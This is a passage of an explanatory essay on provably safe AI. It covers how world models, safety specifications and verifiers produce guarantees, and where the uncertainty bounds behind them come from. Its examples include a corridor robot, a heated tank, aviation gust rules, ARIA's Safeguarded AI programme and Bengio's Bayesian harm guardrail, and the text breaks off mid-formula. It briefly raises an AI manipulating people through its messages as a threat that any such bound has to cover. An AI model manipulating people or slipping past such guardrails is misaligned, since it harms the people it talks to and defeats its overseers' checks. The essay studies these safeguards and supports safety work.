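# Where the uncertainty bounds in provably safe AI proposals come from

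## What a guarantee relative to a world model says

Provably safe AI, also called guaranteed safe AI, is a family of proposals for giving an AI system a mathematical argument that its behaviour will stay within agreed limits. Engineers already produce such arguments for aircraft controllers and small pieces of critical software. Nobody can prove a theorem about a street or a hospital directly, so the theorem is about a model of it, meaning equations or a program that describe the effects of each of the system's actions. The theorem applies to the real street only as far as the street behaves like the model. Each proposal therefore needs a stated bound on how far reality may depart from the model, and researchers disagree about where a trustworthy bound could come from.

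*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that gathers several research agendas under one definition, is the usual reference point. It starts from the weakness of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only on roads like the ones it drove. If human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars, the record no longer supports that figure. A proof relative to a world model also rests on assumptions about the road, but Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that it makes them explicit, so regulators and outsiders can inspect and dispute them.

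The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded similar work since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had dropped a machine-learning phase because its leaders now expected many of the relevant AI capabilities to arrive by default. In May 2026, the programme's director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that early international agreement on a verified "gatekeeper" for powerful AI had become less likely. The revised plan puts tools for formal verification first and applies them initially to cybersecurity.

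### World model, specification and verifier

The architecture has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier produces a certificate, which is evidence such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a world model made of driving scenarios, with models of the car's other components, the weather and the people nearby. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of driving rules ranked by priority.

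"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a specification, a verifier and a world model. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively over-approximate them. An over-approximating model allows everything that reality can do, and possibly more, so a proof that holds for all of the model's behaviours also holds for the real ones.

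In the formal definition, a policy is a rule that maps past observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. Both inputs to this calculation are mathematical objects. Only the over-approximation condition relates the world model to the real world, and the calculation cannot establish that this condition holds.

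The world model returns a set of distributions so that it can represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed as probabilities, while Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. A modeller can represent Knightian uncertainty by nondeterminism, which means listing what may happen without assigning probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, because human behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and readable. The model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against every one of them.

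### Six levels of world model

The paper ranks strategies for building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

- Level 0: there is no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way engineers built the system.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, for instance ones from the scientific literature.
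- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps built with the help of machine learning, that human domain experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: the world model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Level 5 uses no world model, which is demanding because a verifier can then check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, while harm usually depends on what the outputs cause. The paper expects real systems to mix levels, with strict models of sensors and other hardware and looser models of social life.

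"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10, on a separate scale from world models. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability is never above the stated one. At Level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to read. At both levels, the probability is relative to the world model. A Level 10 proof about a simulator at Level 1 on the world-model scale could therefore be mathematically correct even if the simulator misrepresents the real world.

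### A robot in a corridor

A small example makes the dependence concrete. A robot drives down a corridor, and x(k) is its distance in metres from the centre line at step k, positive on one side and negative on the other. The walls are 0.6 m from the centre line. At each step the controller removes a fifth of the offset, and the floor, the wheels and the air add a little of their own:

x(k+1) = 0.8 x(k) + w(k)

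The term w(k) is a disturbance, an influence the model does not predict. The specification requires the robot never to touch a wall. The engineer states that w(k) never exceeds 0.1 m in either direction, which is the uncertainty bound.

Suppose the robot starts on the centre line. After one step it is at most 0.1 m away. After two steps it is at most 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 m away, because four fifths of the earlier push remains. The worst case is a steady push to one side, where the contributions form the geometric series 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …), which sums to 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 m, so the robot always stays at least 0.1 m from the walls.

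A shorter check gives the same result. If the robot is within 0.5 m of the centre line, then one step later it is within 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 m, so it can never leave that band once it is inside. The band is the certificate, and anyone can verify it with this calculation.

If disturbances are bounded by b, the limit is b/0.2, or five times b, which reaches the wall when b is 0.12 m. The 0.1 m of clearance at the wall therefore leaves only 0.02 m of slack in the engineer's bound. If disturbances can exceed 0.12 m, the certificate fails because its premise is false, although the algebra is still correct. For example, a steady push of 0.13 m takes the robot from the centre line into the wall in twelve steps.

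### Ways for the model to be wrong

Control engineers have long sorted such failures by where in the model the error sits. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, put the main sources into one formula:

y = [W(s, θ(t)) + Δ(s)] [u + d(t) + n(t)]

Here u is the controller's command, y is the machine's response, and W is the model that connects them, in which s stands for taking a rate of change. The term d(t) is a bounded disturbance from outside, and n(t) is measurement noise. The parameters θ(t) are numbers in the model that the engineer may not know exactly and that may drift. The last term, Δ(s), stands for unmodelled dynamics, which are real behaviour that the equations leave out. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, a companion page to a control textbook, attributes such omissions to lack of knowledge or a wish for simplicity.

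Any of these can make the robot hit the wall. A disturbance above 0.12 m can do this even if the rest of the model is right, and so can a wrong parameter when the disturbance stays within its bound. If worn wheels leave 84% of the offset after each step instead of 80%, the limit becomes 0.1/(1 − 0.84) = 0.625 m, which is beyond the wall. This error is hard to notice in normal driving, because the two versions of the model predict next positions at most 4 mm apart while the robot stays within 0.1 m of the centre line. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of the predictive models that AI systems use for planning, makes the general point that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because an error in the model can lead to an unsafe decision.

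Unmodelled dynamics can make a guarantee fail even when every number in the model is correct. Suppose the steering responds to the robot's position from three steps earlier, a delay that the equation omits. The controller then removes a fifth of that old offset instead of the current one. With this delay, a steady push of 0.1 m, which the engineer's bound allows, carries the robot from the centre line to the wall in eight steps.

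Some errors in the model can be counted as part of w by making its bound larger. In robust control, according to the textbook chapter *Robust Digital Control Design* (2024), a general description of uncertainty can also cover errors in parameters, "with a certain degree of conservativeness". In the corridor, this makes the result only slightly more conservative. If the engineer knows only that the true factor lies between 0.8 and 0.82, the exact limit is 0.1/0.18, or about 0.556 m. Treating the extra 0.02 as a further disturbance, at most 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 m anywhere between the walls, gives 0.112/0.2 = 0.56 m.

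The steering delay is harder to include in the bound, because its effect depends on how the robot has been moving. During the run into the wall, the gap between the simple equation's prediction and the robot's next position grows to 0.16 m, although no outside push exceeds 0.1 m. An engineer who measured the pushes carefully and used their maximum as the bound would describe the wind correctly, but the bound would be too small for the certificate. Specialists in adaptive control, where a controller estimates unknown parameters while it runs, encountered the same problem. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that by the early 1980s the field had realised that algorithms designed for unknown parameters were not robust to bounded disturbances or to unmodelled dynamics.

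A bound can also be either worst-case or probabilistic. The 0.1 m is a worst-case bound, which limits the size of w without specifying how often any value occurs. A probabilistic bound gives the likelihood of the bad values. Annaswamy and Fradkov make the same distinction for parameters, between problems where the designer knows a parameter's probability distribution and those where the designer knows only a set that contains the parameter.

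The choice can change the verdict on the same robot. If each step pushes it exactly 0.13 m left or right, decided by a fair coin, there is no worst-case certificate, because every push could go the same way. But the robot can reach a wall within the first twelve steps only if all twelve pushes go in the same direction, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048. This figure depends on the extra assumption that the pushes are independent. A draught from a side door that always blew the same way could stay within the size limit but break that independence, and the robot would certainly hit the wall on the twelfth step.

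### How an error rate adds up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues introduce a probabilistic bound in response to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately. They reply that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, and that the guarantee will weaken accordingly. A footnote gives what they call a very simple example. Suppose the specification covers n steps and "the world model is wrong with probability at most ϵ per step". If a verifier proves that the policy satisfies the specification relative to the model, one should believe that the policy will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ϵ)^n.

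The proof applies as long as the model stays right. It stays right for one step with probability at least 1 − ε, for two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. For a controller that takes ten steps a second, this gives the following numbers.

| Period | Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety if ε is one in a million | ε needed for a 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 36,000 | about 96% | about 3 in 10 million |
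| One day | 864,000 | about 42% | about 1 in 100 million |
| One year | 315 million | practically zero | about 3 in 100 billion |

How much a per-step error rate ε guarantees over an hour or a day depends on the length of a step. At a hundred steps a second, an ε of one in a million guarantees only about a 70% chance of no error over an hour, and less than 50% over a day.

The true chance of safety may be far higher than these lower bounds, because the formula treats every model error as a disaster. In the corridor, a single breach usually does no harm, because it takes one push of 0.2 m to reach the wall from anywhere inside the 0.5 m band. However, the certificate supports only the lower bound.

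The guarantee also depends on what "per step" means. The product (1 − ε)^n follows if the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, whatever happened before. If ε limits only the average chance at each step, it might be that no two errors ever occur in the same run. Their probabilities then add, and the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which for the one-day run is about 14% instead of 42%.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, give the exact mathematics for two probabilistic models. Alessandro Abate is also an author of the 2024 paper. They call a state of one model and a state of the other ε-bisimilar if the two look the same to an observer and if, for any set of states one might move to, the other moves to a matching set with a probability no more than ε lower. Matching states must themselves be ε-bisimilar. The probabilities of any observable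 event over k steps then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which is never more than kε. So if the chance of a collision is zero in the model, it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k in the other system, which is the footnote's result.

This bound can't be improved in general, because Bian and Abate construct a pair of states that attains it. The bad event never happens from one state, and from the other it happens with probability ε at every step until it occurs. They also show that the bound depends on how closeness is defined. Some earlier papers used a looser definition, which compares probabilities only for certain groups of states. Under that definition, two states can count as close for any ε above zero and still differ completely after two steps, with one certain to reach a given outcome and the other certain to miss it.

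In their weather example, they replace a continuous model of rain and humidity with a finite one, take ε as 0.001, and compute the chance of two consecutive rainy days within the next three as 0.365437, plus or minus 0.003. The exact answer in the continuous model is 0.365845, well within that margin. They could establish ε because both models were defined by equations. A real corridor has no such equations to compare with a model's, so ε can't be established in the same way.

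The constant ε also fits some kinds of error better than others. A rate per step describes gusts and slips well because they occur step by step. A wrong parameter is there from the start, so the risk it brings doesn't accumulate with each step. If an engineer is 99% sure that the robot's true factor lies below the critical value of about 0.833, and has no doubts about the rest, the guarantee is 99% for both an hour and a year. Unmodelled dynamics may have no effect until the robot enters conditions that nobody has tried, so their rate on past steps may be little help in predicting the next one.

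Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one remedy, certifying a system for a limited period and requiring fresh verification before it continues. A shorter period makes n smaller and the proof easier to find. It does not lower the risk by itself, since twenty-four one-hour certificates at 96% each multiply to the same 42% for the day. Any reduction in risk has to come from noticing that the model has gone wrong, either between periods or through a monitor during operation.

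Better proof tools do not solve this part of the problem. Ammann writes that as proof search and verification scale up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs ...", which people have to understand and audit. The verifier takes the length in the corridor example and the rate in the footnote as given. An engineer might derive the 0.1 m from the physics of wheels and floors or from the largest push in a week of logged driving, and the proof would be the same either way. Dalrymple and colleagues introduce ε with the words "we have reason to believe". Who supplies that reason, for both ε and the 0.1 m, and what it consists of are open questions.

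## Bounds from physical law and expert-audited models

An engineer who understands a machine can often work out a limit on its behaviour before anyone has collected data about it. For example, a tank might hold 100 kg of water at 20 °C, in a room that is no warmer, with a 2 kW electric heater. The heater delivers at most 120 kJ a minute, and warming that much water by one degree takes about 418 kJ. Conservation of energy therefore limits the rise in average temperature to about 0.29 °C a minute, so after 100 minutes the average is still below 49 °C. This limit holds for any software that controls the heater, including software not yet written, which a log of past runs could not establish.

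The law fixes how much a kilojoule warms the water. To get the limit, the engineer also has to assume that the heater never exceeds 2 kW and that nothing else heats the tank. A fire in the next room would violate the second assumption, and the water could then exceed the limit even though the law still held. Anyone who derives a bound from physics has to justify premises like these as well.

### From physical law to verified components

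In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose justifying the premises by also building the AI's surroundings to a formal specification. People write the specification with help from AI. An AI system then writes a program together with a proof that the program meets the specification, a combination known as proof-carrying code. Finding the proof may take a vast search, but checking it takes little compute, and one checker for the MetaMath proof language is only 300 lines of Python. Processors, drones and DNA synthesisers would contain secure hardware that runs a program or carries out a command only if its proof passes the check.

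Physics matters most for hardware, because a processor that runs only verified code offers little protection if an intruder can overheat it, irradiate it or open the case. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, electromagnetic fields, acceleration and pressure, and devices that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. That proof needs a model of the device whose error is known, and they list this among their open problems. Any physical system can be approximated as a computation, they write, so "a key challenge is to quantify and bound errors in such an approximation".

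They defend the effort with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they argue, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. In the tank example, nobody can prove that the water stays below 50 °C unless the axioms include the 2 kW limit, because without it they allow a stronger heater. The actual tank may still be safe. If the axioms include the limit but the real heater exceeds it, the proof still exists, but the water may boil. Someone who knows the hardware therefore still has to check that the axioms fit it.

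Dalrymple and colleagues think that physics can supply many of these axioms. They accept that physics is unfinished, but see good reason to believe that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification can then require the system to stay within those domains. They see computation as the main obstacle, since nobody can verify a robot atom by atom. They would combine models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Each layer drops some detail, so each needs its own error bound. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, bearings and semiconductors, and often determine the remaining values by experiment. Part of the bound for a model described as derived from physics may therefore come from measurement.

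### Claiming only what is known

Most systems are too complicated to derive from basic physics, and the UK programme that ARIA funds planned from the start to rely on experts. In Dalrymple's original programme thesis (2024), AI systems propose changes to a mathematical model after talking to scientists and reading papers and data. A version-control system records every change, and people review each one. The thesis calls the audited model a "root of trust", meaning everything else in the certificate relies on it.

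Experts can vouch for such a model more easily if it claims little. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers several objections, including Andrew Dickson's that proofs cover only a simplified picture of the world. It gives the example of a model that states only that a system's temperature is below 50. If the water in the tank is really at 43 °C, that statement is correct, whereas a more exact prediction of 45 °C would be wrong. If the specification forbids temperatures above 60 °C, the bound is all the verifier needs. In Ammann's terms, the model has to be sound, which means that everything it states is true, but it does not have to be complete, which would mean that every truth follows from it.

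The model must also stay sound as the system changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for this, which compares two procedures. The first lets the real system take a step and then describes the result in the model's coarser terms. The second describes the present state in those terms and then lets the model take a step. Every possible result of the first must be among the results the second allows.

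Suppose the model sorts water temperatures into cool (below 35 °C), warm (35 to 50 °C) and hot (above 50 °C). A minute of heating can make the water hot if it starts at 49.8 °C, but not if it starts at 40 °C. Both temperatures count as warm, so a sound model has to allow a step from warm to hot. If an engineer leaves that step out because it seldom happens, the model is unsound, and a proof based on it may not cover a real case of overheating. With the step included, the model is sound but so conservative that the verifier cannot rule out hot water after two minutes, even when the water starts at 34.9 °C. Narrower bands would make the model less conservative, but they would give the verifier more states to check.

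A sound model can thus be too coarse to certify anything. This was the main complaint in a reply to Ammann by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted but is not one of its authors. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations tight enough to be useful are feasible, and asked for a demonstration project. The temperature example does not show that they are feasible, because it assumes the figure of 50. A short calculation from the heater's rating gives that figure for the tank, but somebody would have to show that a comparable figure exists for a hospital or a power grid.

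### Worst cases over sets of probabilities

Experts often know some probabilities well, know others only within a range, and can give none for what people will do. Suppose the tank also has a cooling pump, which fails with a daily probability between 1% and 4%. If the pump fails, a relief valve prevents overheating nine times out of ten, provided the operator has left the valve switched on. Nobody can say how likely that is. The daily chance of overheating is then as follows.

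| Chance that the pump fails | Valve left on | Valve switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4% | 0.4% | 4% |

A verifier that takes the worst case calculates 4% and rejects the tank if the specification tolerates only 2%. A modeller who assumed a 2.5% failure rate and a 50% chance that the operator leaves the valve on would calculate about 1.4% and approve the same tank. The difference comes entirely from those two assumptions, which no expert was willing to make.

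Statisticians call this imprecise probability. It uses a set of distributions instead of one, so each event has a lower and an upper probability. The set here is infinite, since the pump's failure rate could be any number in its range and the operator might choose at random. The verifier still needs only the four values in the table, because every other case gives an average of them, and an average is never larger than the largest value.

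In the original thesis, Dalrymple asked for a modelling language that could carry such sets from one step to the next, combining ordinary probabilities with nondeterminism. The guarantee sought was that, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some stated percentage. The probability covers the uncertainty that experts can quantify, and requiring the bound to hold for every starting condition covers the rest.

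Ammann also mentions infra-Bayesianism, a theory associated with Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on learning theory ARIA funds. An ordinary Bayesian learner weighs hypotheses that each assign a probability to everything it might observe, and the usual guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of distributions, so it can describe the tank in detail and leave the operator's behavior unspecified. The learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result over the set.

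Using a set of distributions creates a problem for learning that a single distribution does not. If the learner updates each distribution separately after an observation and then takes the worst case again, it may abandon a plan that was best when it started. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by attaching a number to each distribution for the value expected from outcomes that did not happen. The 1% and the 4% still have to come from someone who knows pumps, because the mathematics does not produce them.

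### Gust loads as a precedent

Aircraft designers have worked for decades with a set of disturbances that experts wrote down. In the current US rule, eCFR's *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads*, the designer assumes that an aeroplane in level flight meets a single gust that rises smoothly to a peak and dies away again. At normal design speeds, the reference gust velocity is 56 feet per second at sea level. It falls in a straight line to 44 at 15,000 feet and in another to 20.86 at 60,000 feet. The distance H over which the gust builds to its peak can be anything from 30 to 350 feet. The formula for the peak velocity, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) prints it, is:

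U_ds = U_ref × F_g × (H/350)^(1/6)

U_ref is the reference velocity, and F_g is an adjustment for the aircraft's weights and maximum altitude. The last factor makes short gusts weaker, so a gust with an H of 30 feet has about 66% of the velocity of one with an H of 350 feet. A weaker gust can do more damage than the strongest one, because a flexible wing responds most when the timing of the push matches the rate at which the wing naturally sways. An aircraft flying at 800 feet per second crosses a gust with an H of 200 feet in half a second, which would strain a wing that naturally sways about twice a second. Engineers must therefore try enough values of H to find the worst response for each load on the structure. A verifier searches for the worst case over an uncertainty set in the same way.

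*Revised Discrete Gust Load Design Requirements* (1994), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed the present method, traces the numbers back to 1933, when the government's aeronautics research agency began measuring gusts in flight with simple analogue equipment. Those measurements led to improved design rules in the 1940s. From 1946, a new recorder logged speed, load factor and height on many types of airliner, and regulators used the data to raise the peak gust velocities and change the assumed shape of the gust. A later British programme took readings from digital flight recorders often enough to capture gusts of many lengths. The FAA used the British data to support its proposed velocities, and adopted the new rule in *Revised Discrete Gust Load Design Requirements* (1996).

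Engineers could use the equations for an aircraft's response to calculate the loads from a gust and, in reverse, to estimate gusts from recorded jolts. The gust velocities came from several decades of flights, and from committees that decided how to turn the records into a rule, rather than from physics. The set of gusts to check also depended partly on the aircraft. Earlier US rules set a single gust length for each wing size, and the FAA moved to a range of lengths because airliners had become faster, larger and more flexible.

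The weather can exceed the resulting figures. Under one method in the US regulation *14 C.F.R. Appendix G to Part 25*, since withdrawn, designers determined the gust load that an aircraft would exceed 2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or once in 50,000 flight hours on average. A fleet that flies three million hours a year would exceed it about 60 times. The aircraft need not break when this happens, since US rules require a structure to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. Regulators thus chose an acceptable rate of exceedance and added a margin, so the resulting bound is a weaker claim than the 0.1 m limit in the corridor example.

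The FAA kept separate rules for single gusts and for continuous turbulence because, it wrote in 1994, "the nature of gusts was not completely defined", and some gusts might fall outside the statistics for turbulence. It also left out a single-gust test at the lower speed used for maximum gust intensity, on condition that airlines kept their existing practices in severe turbulence, so the bound depended partly on how pilots behave.

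A later revision in the Federal Register (2014) required designers to check single gusts at that lower speed as well. It also changed the turbulence figures to reflect measurements in service and extended the table of gust velocities from 50,000 to 60,000 feet. The old table ended at 26 feet per second. The new one ends at 20.86, exactly the value given by continuing the old table's last straight line for another 10,000 feet.

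Gust loads are good evidence that experts can write a public, usable bound on a complicated disturbance and correct it over time, but much weaker evidence that they can derive one from physical law. The experts also relied on decades of flights through an atmosphere that all aircraft share, and few applications of AI have a comparable record.

### Rubber, viruses and people

Physical law becomes less helpful for bounding error well before systems reach the scale of a city or an economy. Ammann's example of a useful abstraction comes from a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to win some matches against people. Ammann notes that this abstraction has no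 certified error bound, and suggests that a monitor could detect deviations and switch to a backup controller. Rubber obeys known physics, but that alone did not bound the error in the spring model. Winning matches does not bound it either, because a robot can misjudge some bounces badly and still win.

Ammann makes the more ambitious argument that, to guarantee a virus cannot infect people, one "just" has to compare every protein it encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, one would model a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius to check whether the viral protein can help the virus enter the cell. If no pair allows entry, the virus is not a threat. This avoids having to predict how often an infected person will cough, which would take impossible amounts of data and computation. Ammann calls this method a sound over-approximation and accepts that it would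 also reject some useful gene therapies.

A sound method may reject harmless sequences but must never pass a dangerous one, and the test as stated could pass one. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, which a list of proteins leaves out. HIV normally needs two human proteins, one after the other, so a test that checks each pair separately could miss the combination. Dengue virus can enter some cells with the help of the patient's antibodies. Biologists could add sugars, combinations and antibodies to the list because they already know of these routes. An undiscovered route would stay off the list, and the proof would not reveal the omission.

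The calculation for each pair of proteins also needs a bound. A virus with ten proteins and a cell with 3,000 surface proteins have 30,000 interactions to model, and the guarantee fails if the model classifies even one dangerous interaction as safe. Ammann says the wider plan, which adds a store of antibodies and a monitoring network, is too hard for current capabilities. The example shows what an over-approximation of infection might look like, but nobody has yet established that the model in it is an over-approximation.

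In a comment on the same post, Omohundro proposes a proof that does not involve biology. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser cannot make anything else. This is far easier to prove, but the scheme relies on the board's judgement of each sequence and blocks every new sequence until the board approves it.

Human behaviour is harder to bound than that of rubber or viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that engineers may be unable to build accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Ammann thinks the approach best suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It fits less well where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. A grid operator can forecast the demand of a million households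 because their differences largely cancel out, but can't forecast when one household will switch on its kettle. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be formally specified.

In the comments below Ammann's post, one reader asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that messages totalling fewer than N bits cannot manipulate a person, and then limiting how much the AI may communicate. A verifier could easily use such a bound, but the second reader added that nobody knows good values for N. Unlike the heater, human susceptibility to persuasion has no rating that an inspector can measure.

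Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about complexity by arguing that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But a planner can succeed by correcting its course as it goes, without a bound on its errors, and its predictions might exist only in a form that people cannot audit. The argument makes good prediction more plausible, but it does not give experts an error bound they can defend.

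### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was meant to try the audited-model route on real systems. Dalrymple's original thesis aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and running mobile networks. Each would have required a model of something outside the computer, with limits that experts in the field could accept.

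The first large change came in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled the competition for the machine-learning phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls expecting that the competition would probably end with no winner. Ammann reports in the May 2026 thesis that ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

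ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. It explains on its programme page that rapid progress had overturned one of the programme's assumptions, that developers might keep dangerous dual-use AI from the public. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become technical adviser. The first-round physical projects continue to their planned end. In one of them, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

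ARIA and Dalrymple attribute the move to urgency and the faster feedback that software offers. Bounds are also a much smaller problem in software, because people designed the programming language and the processor and so can write an almost exact model of a program's behaviour. Ammann points to HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. That result supports proofs about code, but it does not establish how large a gust or a surge in demand to allow for. The physical projects that might have tested such limits on a larger scale are no longer the ARIA programme's first priority.

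The May 2026 thesis keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later goals and still calls for a framework that holds both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Ammann proposes a more modest aim for scientific models of epidemics, climate, ecosystems and economies. Because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A checker could then establish that two parts of an epidemic model use the same population figures, or that the model's assumptions do not contradict one another. Such checks would be useful to scientists and would make the model easier for reviewers to audit. But a model can be internally consistent even if its transmission rate is half the true one, so a consistency check does not bound how far the real epidemic may depart from the forecast.

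## Bounds from a Bayesian posterior over theories

An epidemiologist who does not know an epidemic's transmission rate can still list several possible rates, make a forecast from each, and see which rates the case counts support. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025, wants to derive safety bounds for AI in a similar way, on a much larger scale. His paper *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes to admit every explanatory hypothesis that the data do not contradict. A verifier would take the worst case over a set, as it did for the tank, but this set would consist of theories that the data leave plausible, and it would shrink as evidence came in.

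### A committee with one correct member

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. Suppose the AI proposes an action, and nine of the ten members put the chance of harm at 1% while the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, which would pass a limit of 10%, but if the tenth member is right, the true chance is 60%. The committee's highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's, so a guardrail that uses it is safe whoever is right.

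Theories fit the data to different degrees, so some should get more weight than others. A theory's prior is its weight before any data arrive. Its likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Its posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the theories sum to one.

Suppose the corridor robot's engineer has two theories about a new floor. If the floor is dry, the robot skids on 1% of steps, and if it is slippery, on 10%. The engineer gives "dry" a prior of 90% and "slippery" 10%. The robot skids on its first step. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a skid gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for dry and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for slippery, so the posterior for slippery rises to about 53%. After fifty more steps without a skid, it falls to about 0.9%.

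The robot now proposes a fast run, which has a 0.1% chance of a crash on a dry floor and a 20% chance on a slippery one. The average crash probability under the posterior is just under 0.3%. A guardrail that still treats the slippery floor as plausible reports 20%. The 2024 paper addresses when the guardrail may stop treating the slippery floor as plausible.

### Independent data

The simpler result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the theories can be listed one by one, that no two make identical predictions, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. The posterior of the true theory then tends to one as data accumulate. From some number of observations N onwards, it exceeds the posterior of every other theory.

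For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the theory's posterior by its harm probability for the proposed action. It picks the theory with the largest product, the "cautious but plausible" one, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. After N observations, this bound is never below the true probability of harm. By then, every false theory has a smaller posterior than the true one, so a false theory that also gave a lower harm probability than the true one would have a smaller product and would not be picked.

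Nobody knows N, and the data don't show when it has passed. After fifty clean steps on the new floor, the slippery theory still has the larger product, and the bound is 20%. After sixty, the dry theory has the larger product, and the bound falls to 0.1%. On a slippery floor, sixty clean steps would happen about once in 560 attempts. If that happened, the bound would be 200 times too low, but the theorem would still be correct because N would come later.

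Bengio and colleagues show what the rate of convergence depends on, but do not derive a general rate. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds for the true theory against a rival by an amount that measures how much their predictions differ. If the true theory is that a coin is fair and the rival is that it lands heads 51% of the time, that amount is about 0.0002. If the rival started with a million times the prior weight of the true theory, the true theory would need about 69,000 tosses on average to catch up. Theories that differ only in how often they predict a rare accident can take as long to tell apart.

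### Dependent data

Independence is an unrealistic assumption for an agent, because each action affects what it observes next. The second family of results drops this assumption and also allows theories with identical predictions. The true theory may then never dominate the posterior, but for any δ between 0 and 1, the probability is at least 1 − δ that its posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior.

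The posterior on the true theory falls to a twentieth of its prior only if the weighted mixture of all the theories made the data twenty times as probable as the true theory did. At any given moment, data that come from the true theory have at most a one in twenty chance of meeting this condition. By Ville's inequality, the chance that they ever meet it during the whole run is also at most one in twenty. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of the posterior to the price of a stock that never rises in expectation. Such a price can grow twentyfold at most one time in twenty, because otherwise a buyer could expect a profit.

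Proposition 4.5 turns this into a bound on harm. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and chooses a cut-off α. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability that any theory in this plausible set assigns to the action. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

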